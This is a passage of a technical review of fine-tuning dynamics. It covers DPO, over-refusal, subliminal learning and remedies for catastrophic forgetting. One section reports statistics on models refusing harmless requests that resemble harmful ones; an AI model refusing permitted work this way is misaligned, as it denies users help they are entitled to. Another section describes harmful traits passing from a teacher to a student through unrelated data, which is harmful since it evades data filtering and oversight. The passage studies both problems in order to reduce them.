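Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, change the DPO loss directly. They argue that the factor 1 − a shrinks too late, because a rejected answer can already be very unlikely while a is still between 0.8 and 0.99. Their method multiplies the rejected answer's term by a weight that approaches zero as the answer's average log-probability per token falls. They added a gentler first stage of fine-tuning and tested the combination on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The model scored 74.6% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, compared with 71.1% with ordinary DPO.

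A more recent explanation, by Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, is based on curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the logits move in a given direction. They split the residual into components along the directions of curvature. To first order, a step multiplies each component by

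1 − η μ λ

where λ is the curvature in that direction and μ is the squared length of the features entering the output layer. With an ordinary step, every component shrinks. A step that pushes an answer down corresponds to a negative η, so every component grows, and those with high curvature grow fastest.

In the film example with μ = 1, the two curvatures are about 0.33 and 0.13, so the components grow by factors of 1.33 and 1.13. The direction with the higher curvature moves probability to "good", mostly from "fine" and the rest from "bad".

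Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights, which adds a correction that depends on curvature. Luo and colleagues prove that this can slow the squeezing if the shift has the right sign, and they propose a version that needs little extra computation because it shifts only the output layer. When they used it to train Pythia-2.8B to summarise posts, the preferred answers became more likely and the most likely responses stopped gaining probability. Their theory describes the same effect as Ren and Sutherland's proof in more detail, and both treat the features as fixed. The experiment shows that a correction based on the theory can work in a model whose features change.

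Training on answers sampled from the model can still involve negative steps. Ren extended the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and lowers the probability of those that score below the group's average.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests relies on transfer, because the training examples cannot include every harmful request. The same updates can also cause over-refusal, a form of interference in which the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

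In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the over-refusal problem by fine-tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary prompts with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. As the models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that resembled them, eventually over 20%. Even for a question about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% in the early and middle parts of training.

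To connect this to the kernel, they compared 25 prompts of each kind. They considered only the answer's first token, since a model that begins with "I'm sorry" will usually go on to refuse. The kernel between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was large before fine-tuning and stayed large throughout. A step that raises the probability of a refusal to one kind of prompt should therefore also raise it for the other.

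Lu and colleagues then tried to reduce this similarity before training the model to refuse. In an extra stage, they froze the upper layers and trained roughly the lower half of the network to produce different hidden activations for harmful prompts and look-alikes. The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training and with refusal training that includes the look-alikes as additional examples.

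| Model | Training | Look-alikes answered | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | look-alikes added | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | separation first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | ordinary | 59% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | look-alikes added | 59% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | separation first | 85% | 91% |

The look-alikes in this test came from OR-Bench, a different collection from the one used in training. The separation stage reduced the kernel between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes and left most other similarities nearly unchanged. This supports the kernel explanation better than the measurements alone, because changing the similarity also changed the amount of over-refusal. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the separation stage also used 500 extra harmful prompts.

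Lu and colleagues also found that the method lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 45% to 39%. An AI judge preferred its general answers to those of the ordinarily trained model in only 46% of comparisons.

### Subliminal learning

Over-refusal spreads between prompts that look alike, but fine-tuning can also change a model's outputs on prompts with no apparent connection to the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone, and the student also came to prefer owls. If a teacher can pass on harmful traits in the same way, removing harmful content from its outputs will not necessarily keep the student from acquiring those traits.

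Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this happens, assuming that teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on any loss, which represents the trait. The student then takes one small gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. Under these conditions, the angle between the two steps is at most 90 degrees. If it is less than 90 degrees, a small enough student step also lowers the teacher's loss.

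The proof for squared error is short. Let d be the teacher's step, and let J list the weight-gradients of the outputs on the student's training input. The step changes the teacher's outputs on that input by approximately J d, so the student's residual is −J d and its own step is η Jᵀ J d. The inner product of the two steps is

d · (η Jᵀ J d) = η ‖J d‖²

which cannot be negative. Since d points down the gradient of the teacher's loss, the student's step lowers that loss too, unless J d is zero. The argument never requires the student's input to have anything to do with the trait.

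A linear unit with two weights shows why the conditions matter. Suppose the teacher starts with both weights at zero and takes one step on the input (1, 1) with target 1. With a step size of 0.1, its weights become (0.1, 0.1). The student then takes one step, with the same step size, to match the teacher's output on a different input.

| Student's starting weights | Student's training input | Student's output for (1, 1) | Loss for (1, 1) |
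|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 → 0.01 | 0.500 → 0.490 |
| (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 → 0 | 0.500 → 0.500 |
| (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 → 0.46 | 0.125 → 0.146 |

In the top row, the student improves on an example it was not trained on, although its output moves only a twentieth as far as the teacher's. In the middle row, the teacher's step did not change its output on the training input, so the student has nothing to learn from. In the bottom row, the student starts from different weights, and training it to imitate the teacher makes its output for (1, 1) worse.

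### Tests in small networks

The theorem covers a single gradient step, but students take many, and the alignment could disappear after the first. Kitkana and Arora tested whether it does in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), using a digit classifier that Cloud and colleagues had devised. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits without any training on the extra outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise.

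Over 100 runs, the students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although they had never seen a digit or a label. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the extra outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The two gradients had a positive inner product on 78% of steps, but their mean cosine was only 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles.

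A cosine of 0.0075 is small, but in a network with about 270,000 weights, as here, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.002, positive or negative. Over the roughly 295 steps of a run, random effects mostly cancel out, while a consistent bias accumulates. If all the steps had the same length and the digit gradient kept the same direction, a cosine of 0.0075 would carry the student about 2.2 step lengths along that direction, compared with typically 0.03 for random steps. About one step in five had a cosine of the opposite sign, so a test of any single step could easily miss the effect.

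To test whether the alignment was responsible, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each student's gradient along the digit gradient whenever the two were positively aligned. Accuracy fell to 10%, although the students matched the extra outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the small shared component mattered. But they left the gradient unchanged on steps where the alignment was negative, so the intervention removed helpful effects and kept harmful ones. Removing the component at every step would be a cleaner test.

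The students also trained with Adam, whose steps do not follow the raw gradients, so the measured cosine doesn't show exactly how well their steps aligned with the digit task.

Weakening the alignment was not enough to prevent the transfer. A penalty kept the student's extra outputs near their initial values and was strongest at the start of training. It reduced the early alignment, but learning sped up again as the penalty faded, and accuracy still reached 49%.

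Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the transfer from the kernel. The digit outputs and the extra outputs use separate weights in the last layer, so a step on one can affect the other only through the layers below. After a single step, the effect passes through a product of two kernels, from the digit outputs to the extra outputs and back. This product has the form M Mᵀ, so it cannot reverse the direction of the teacher's correction. The number of extra outputs limits how much of the correction can pass. Over many steps the two kernels no longer match, because the weights have moved and the teacher has also learned from other examples. Li and colleagues argue that part of the favourable structure survives, but the single-step guarantee no longer applies.

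*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares quantum models with ordinary networks and shows how the transfer from teacher to student can fail. In ordinary networks with extra outputs, students did about as well as their teachers until the teachers' weights had moved too far from the shared starting weights. As the teacher's learning rate increased, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell.

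How much of a trait transfers also depends on which outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained teachers on digits and clothing, with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped, and had students copy only the digit outputs. A student with four hidden units picked up about 41% as much of the swap as its teacher. Wider students picked up less, and convolutional ones almost none. Under its conditions, the theorem rules out the student moving away from the teacher's trait, but it does not guarantee noticeable transfer.

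### Tests in language models

The owl experiment differs from the theorem because the teacher takes no gradient step for the student to follow. The instruction to love owls changes the teacher's outputs but not its weights.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's hidden activations. Adding this vector is equivalent to changing a layer's biases, which brings the teacher closer to the theorem's assumptions.

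Blank and colleagues fine-tuned student models on 10,000 number sequences from teacher models that had been told to love a particular animal. The average change in the students' hidden activity pointed in nearly the same direction as the teacher's vector. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. Adding the vector to a teacher without any instruction passed the preference on. Undoing the change in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all of it.

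This account also explains why some preferences fail to transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally picked up the preferences whose vectors most changed the original model's stated preference, with a correlation of 0.75. For four animals, the vector had no effect on the original model, and none of these preferences transferred. Blank and colleagues also found that adding a model's own vector helped it predict number sequences from the same model, but did not reliably help with sequences from a different model. This fits the theorem's requirement of a shared starting point.

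The training method mattered more than the theorem would suggest. In three language models, Blank and colleagues found that a preference transferred only when they used both low-rank fine-tuning and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Training all the weights produced no measurable preference, and neither did plain gradient descent, although it fitted the number sequences about as well.

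Blank and colleagues attribute the failure of plain gradient descent to a small fraction of weights with very large gradients. These gradients outweigh a weak but consistent component of the update along the teacher's vector, and Adam scales them down. In one test, the researchers froze the tenth of the weights that Adam had scaled down most and gave all the others the same step size. The preference still transferred, so the student does not need a separately adjusted step size for every weight, as long as the largest gradients don't dominate the update.

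The theorem gives the direction of a small step but not the size of the effect, so these results are consistent with it. But they make the theorem a poor guide to which language models will acquire a trait. In small classifiers, Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning worked with different optimisers and even after a single step of plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues cannot fully explain why language models differ.

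Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers carries the preference. Zur and colleagues proposed that some number tokens are entangled with animal names, so that raising the probability of one raises the other. Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect persists without the entangled tokens, and attributed it instead to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. A steering vector could influence the choice at those positions, so their explanation is compatible with one.

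The role of the optimiser is also unsettled. Blank and colleagues report that another group has obtained subliminal learning in language models with carefully tuned plain gradient descent, but say they could not reproduce the result with that group's settings.

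## Experiments that try to reduce interference

A gradient step on x changes the output at x′ by about −η r(x) K(x, x′), according to the one-step formula. Researchers have tried to reduce interference by making the kernel K smaller for unrelated inputs, changing the step's direction so that it disturbs other outputs less, altering the targets that determine the residual r, and keeping old examples in the loss so that later steps correct the unwanted changes. Each method acts on one part of the mechanism, so its success or failure is evidence about that part. Any of them could also remove the transfer that lets a network generalise, so a lower forgetting score alone doesn't show that a method works.

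### Separate features

Liu and colleagues built an extreme case from two rooms, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The agent should head for the bottom right corner in one room and the top left in the other. When a DQN agent trained in the first room and then moved to the second, its performance in the first room collapsed, even though its input included the room number. A linear agent with tile coding, a set of fixed features that each respond to a block of nearby positions, kept its performance because the two rooms had no features in common, which made the kernel between them zero. Separating the rooms did no harm here, because they call for opposite moves and training in one would have helped little in the other. In most tasks, nobody knows in advance which inputs to separate.

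Liu and colleagues also designed algorithms that minimise their measure of interference during training. The algorithms reduced interference and made agents more stable in several classic control tasks. This is better evidence that interference causes instability than the correlation they found across agents, because it comes from changing the interference.

### Elephant activations

Lan and colleagues wanted a network to separate dissimilar inputs by itself. Because their kernel analysis called for sparse slopes as well as sparse activity, they proposed the elephant function, which is close to zero and nearly flat outside a narrow range of pre-activations z:

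Elephant(z) = h / (1 + |z/a|^d)

The constant h sets the height, a the width and d the steepness of the sides. With h = 1, a = 1 and d = 4, the output is 1 at a pre-activation of 0, 0.5 at 1 and 0.06 at 2. In the limit of very large d, the kernel between two inputs is provably zero if every hidden unit's pre-activations for them differ by more than 2a. This condition is strict, and the function's sides would be vertical in that limit, leaving almost no slope for training the hidden weights. The experiments used d = 4 or 8.

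In the simplest test, a network with 1,000 hidden units was trained on 200 points on a sine curve, once each, from left to right. The mean squared error afterwards was 0.473 with ReLU and 0.008 with elephant units. An output of zero everywhere would give an error of 0.5. A network trained to have sparse activity, but with an ordinary activation function, had an error of 0.406, which supports the claim that sparse activity alone does little to reduce interference.

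In four small reinforcement learning tasks, cutting the replay buffer from 10,000 transitions to as few as 32 hurt DQN badly with other activation functions but not with elephant units. On ten Atari games with a buffer of a million transitions, DQN had a higher average score with elephant units than with ReLU in eight games (14,339 against 9,560 in River Raid), the same score in one and a lower score in one. With Rainbow, a more elaborate version of DQN, elephant units were ahead in only five games, and with SAC they had no clear advantage.

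The elephant networks also differed from the others in normally using layer normalisation, trainable heights and widths, and biases spread evenly over a range, so some of the gain may come from these rather than from the activation function.

Lan and colleagues compared the gradients of 32 randomly sampled transitions. In networks with elephant units, the cosines between these gradients stayed near zero throughout training, while ReLU networks had some that were clearly positive and some clearly negative. Elephant units had therefore removed helpful effects between these transitions along with harmful ones. Randomly sampled transitions are mostly far apart, so nearby states may still have helped each other. The width a controls how near states must be to affect each other, and its best value varied from about 0.1 in one game to 1.2 in another. Lan and colleagues know of no principled way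 to choose it.

### Updating a few memory slots

A second way to reduce overlap is to leave the activity alone and change fewer weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both of them lists of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose keys best match the current activity and outputs a weighted sum of their values. Fine-tuning changes only the values of a few hundred slots per step and freezes everything else. The tangent kernel between two contexts is then

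K = Σ p_i(x) p_i(x′) (s(x)·s(x′))

where the sum runs over the trainable slots, p_i is the weight on slot i, and s is the backward sensitivity of the layer's weighted sum. If two contexts read no trainable slot in common, a step on one has no effect on the other.

The method picks slots that the current batch reads often and ordinary text reads rarely. A slot's score is

(share of this batch's reads) × log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

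where n is how many of N = 1,000 batches of pretraining text read the slot. A slot with 2% of the current reads scores zero if every background batch also reads it. One with 1% scores about 0.046 if only nine do.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using several paraphrases of one fact at each step. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, and scored its answers by their overlap with the correct ones. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after low-rank fine-tuning and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, though the model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

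This comparison used plain gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW for full and low-rank fine-tuning. When all three used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less, but by a smaller margin. When all three used plain gradient descent, full and low-rank fine-tuning forgot less than they had with AdamW, but also learned less.

The choice of slots mattered as well as their number. Training every slot that a batch read caused more forgetting, and so did training an equal number of slots chosen only by how often the batch read them. The kernel formula predicts this, because changing slots that many other inputs also read changes the network's outputs on those inputs.

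The model still showed one useful kind of transfer, from one wording to another, since it trained on statements and answered questions. Lin and colleagues found that the paraphrases of a fact and the matching question typically shared 100 to 500 slots. They did not test whether learning one fact helped with related facts.

*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for memory layers added to an existing model with half a billion parameters. The researchers trained the model on medical exam questions and measured forgetting by its accuracy on trivia questions and its perplexity (lower is better) on encyclopedia text.

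| Training | Medical questions | Trivia questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Low-rank | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The sparse method forgot almost nothing but gained only about half as much as the others. Gupta and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal gains, so the sparse method may have forgotten less partly because it learned less. The added layers made the model about 10% larger. Results also depended on the rule for scoring slots. With Lin and colleagues' rule, the gain on medical questions was only 0.2 points. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, found that the better rule depended on the training task.

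*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) compares a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks. The two had similar losses after pretraining. When training continued, their average gains on books, mathematics, code and German text were within 1% of each other, but the dense model forgot 21% more. Sparse updates can therefore reduce forgetting without reducing learning, though forgetting fell much less than in Lin and colleagues' experiment. The models also differed in size, and the researchers froze the part of the mixture-of-experts model that chooses the subnetworks.

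### Projecting the gradient

Instead of reducing the kernel, one can change the direction of the step. Let g be the loss gradient on the new example, and let u be the output's weight-gradient at an old example, scaled to length 1. The projected gradient is

g′ = g − (g·u) u

The remaining part of g is at right angles to u, so a small step along it leaves the old output unchanged to first order. With several old examples, the method removes the part of g that lies in the space spanned by all their output gradients. It has to use output gradients because the loss gradient of a perfectly learned example is zero, so removing that gradient's direction from g would not protect the example's output.

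In the earlier two-example sequence, example A has input (1, 0) and target 1, and example B has input (0.8, 0.6) and target −1. After the first update on A, the weights are (1, 0) and the error on B is 1.8, so the gradient for B is (1.44, 1.08). Removing the part along A's input leaves (0, 1.08).

| Update on B | Weights afterwards | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, step size 1 | (−0.44, −1.08) | −0.44 | −1 |
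| Projected, step size 1 | (1, −1.08) | 1 | 0.152 |
| Projected, step size 2.78 | (1, −3) | 1 | −1 |

The larger projected step reaches the joint solution in one update, while plain alternating updates took 25 steps to get close. But at step size 1, projection removes 36% of the error on B, and it would remove only 2% if the cosine between the inputs were 0.99. Each protected example can also use up one direction in weight space, until none is left for learning. In a deep network, the stored gradients become inaccurate as the weights change.

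Projection also removes helpful transfer. If the output for A is still wrong and an ordinary step on B would improve it, the projected step leaves the error in place. A method could keep the improvement by removing the shared part only when it would raise the loss on A.

Hidekel and Raviv tested a version of projection that protects only the strongest directions of earlier gradients. A frozen image network with a trainable output layer learned 100 classes, ten at a time. Final accuracy with this method was about 10%, compared with almost 40% for the best remedies. They argue that the protected directions in weight space do not match the changes in output that cause forgetting.

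The 10% accuracy could mean that the network knew only the last ten classes, or that it kept the first ten and could learn nothing more, since either network would score at most 10%. The result also isn't evidence against projection in general. With only a linear layer to train, removing the directions of all the stored gradients from each update would keep every stored output exactly fixed, so the failure must depend on which directions the method left unprotected or on how few it left for learning.

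### Correcting the targets

Li and Hiratani leave both the kernel and the direction of the gradient unchanged and alter the targets to cancel the shift that single-example updates cause:

Y_corrected = Y (γI + K)⁻¹ (I/η + K^U)

For examples A and B, with a step size of 1 and no penalty, the corrected targets are 5 and −1. The first target is set to allow for interference from the second update, so the update on A overshoots A's true target and takes the weights to (5, 0). The update on B still interferes with A's output, but it brings the weights to (1, −3), where both outputs match the true targets.

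This requires knowing B before training on A, so Li and Hiratani derived a version that uses only examples that have already arrived. It estimates what the network would have predicted if it had been trained jointly on the stored examples, and adjusts the next block of targets accordingly. This version is less powerful because, for a single output, a new target for B can change only the size of the step on B, not its direction.

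They tested the second version on two image tasks. In Split CIFAR-10, the ten classes form five pairs, and the network uses the same two outputs for every pair, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. In CORe50, 50 kinds of object arrive in nine groups. Every method in the table that uses old data could store 10% of the examples.

| Method | Split CIFAR-10 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 57.2% | 13.6% |
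| Corrected targets | 64.6% | 22.5% |
| Replay with true labels | 69.5% | 28.3% |
| Replay with old outputs | 66.6% | 12.0% |
| Replay with corrected targets | 67.6% | 32.0% |

Corrected targets beat plain training on both tasks. Softening the labels alone did not have this effect, so the particular corrections mattered. Replaying the stored examples with their true labels worked even better. Target correction needs half as many weight updates as replay, which could matter on hardware where changing weights takes a lot of resources. But it also has to compute kernels between examples and invert a matrix, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of examples.

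The correction is meant to reach the same solution as joint training, so it does not inherently tend to remove transfer. It did not clearly improve results on a single shuffled pass through CIFAR-10, which is expected if shuffling already prevents most of the lasting harm.

### Keeping old examples or outputs in the loss

Replay restores the corrections to old outputs that blocked training lacks. Distillation stores old inputs too, but penalises any departure from the outputs that the network gave before the new task. Hidekel and Raviv's spectral regularisation penalises only part of that departure:

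(μ/k) Σ_j (u_j·[f − f_old])²

Here f and f_old are the current and earlier outputs on the stored inputs, u_1 to u_k are the strongest eigenmodes of the old task's kernel, and μ is the penalty's strength. The penalty does not apply to other changes in the outputs.

Elastic weight consolidation stores no examples. It penalises changes in the weights:

(λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

The importance F_i is the average squared gradient of the old loss with respect to weight i, and λ sets the strength.

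Hidekel and Raviv compared these methods on handwritten digits (Split-MNIST) and small photographs (Split CIFAR-10), with two new classes per task. All tasks shared one output layer with ten labels, unlike in Li and Hiratani's version. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on a task after the network learned it.

| Method | Digits: forgetting | Digits: final accuracy | Photographs: forgetting | Photographs: final accuracy |
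|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.6 | 19.7% | 85.8 | 17.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.5 | 19.8% | 88.7 | 18.7% |
| Replay | 53.3 | 56.7% | 82.7 | 21.5% |
| Distillation | 23.9 | 80.3% | 77.4 | 29.0% |
| Spectral regularisation | 11.3 | 77.9% | 51.6 | 32.0% |

The network forgot least with spectral regularisation, but on the digits it was more accurate with distillation because it had learned the tasks better in the first place. Adding the forgetting on the first four tasks back to the final accuracy gives an average accuracy, just after learning each task, of about 99% with distillation and 87% with spectral regularisation. For the photographs, the figures are about 91% and 73%. Much of the reduction in forgetting therefore came with poorer learning of new tasks.

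Distillation and spectral regularisation also hold old outputs near their earlier values, even when those values were wrong, so they can block improvements from later tasks. Replay with true labels does not tie outputs to their earlier values. The forgetting score measures only the net drop in performance on each task, so it can't show how much transfer a method prevented.

### Why penalties on weight change did so poorly

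Elastic weight consolidation failed because it penalises changes to each weight separately, whereas the outputs depend on combinations of weights. Hidekel and Raviv found that it did identify the right weights to protect, since its importance scores almost perfectly matched the ranking of weights by their influence on the vulnerable eigenmodes, with a rank correlation of 0.996.

Suppose a linear unit must keep its output for the input (1, 1), which is w₁ + w₂. Raising both weights by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2, while raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. Because the weights are equally important, a penalty on changes to individual weights is the same for both updates. If it is strong enough to prevent the first, it also prevents the second, which would have been a safe way to learn something new. A penalty on changes to the output would apply only to the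 first.

Measurements after one further task agree with this. Elastic weight consolidation roughly halved the squared drift in the old outputs, both along the ten strongest modes (from 177,000 to 85,000) and outside them (from 5,000 to 2,800). Spectral regularisation reduced the drift along those ten modes to 25.

The shared output layer increased the interference. After learning the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the network with elastic weight consolidation classified only 1.3% of the old digits correctly. When restricted to the old labels, it got 84.4% right, compared with 29.8% for a network trained without a remedy. It could still tell a 3 from a 4, but its outputs for the new labels had risen above its outputs for those two digits.

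### Results from other set-ups

These figures come from a small workshop study, and the ranking of the methods changes with the set-up. When Hidekel and Raviv gave each task its own output layer and told the network which one to use, elastic weight consolidation reached 88.4% accuracy on the photographs and lost 1.2 points to forgetting, the least of any method. Distillation was slightly more accurate, at 89.2%, and training without a remedy reached 79.2%.

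The amount of stored data also affects which method does best. With 20 stored digits, a version of spectral regularisation that protected 50 modes scored 71.8% and distillation scored 67.1%. With 200, distillation scored 92.4% and spectral regularisation 88.3%. Replay may also have done poorly on the photographs because too few were stored. Hidekel and Raviv's closer analysis of replay used 200 pictures. Li and Hiratani stored 3,000 and found replay among the best methods, although their version of the task was easier.

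Accuracy without any remedy varies widely between experiments. On the same five pairs of digits with shared outputs, Lan and colleagues' ordinary ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units reached 66.5%, compared with the 19.7% reported above. They made one pass through the data and tuned the learning rate among very small values, so training on each pair probably overwrote less of what the network had learned from the previous one. An online form of elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy to 70.8%, and elephant units raised it to 72.3%. With 10,000 hidden units, elastic weight consolidation no longer helped (60.9%, against 62.1% without it), while elephant units reached 80.2%.

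For language models, the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) rates access to earlier data during training as the most reliable remedy. In experiments by Chu and colleagues, drawing a quarter of the training tokens from the original pretraining text reduced forgetting by about 70%, but also reduced the gain on the new material by about 6%. The total number of tokens stayed the same, so the models saw a quarter less new text. Some of that 6% reduction may therefore come from the smaller amount of new text rather than from replay removing transfer.
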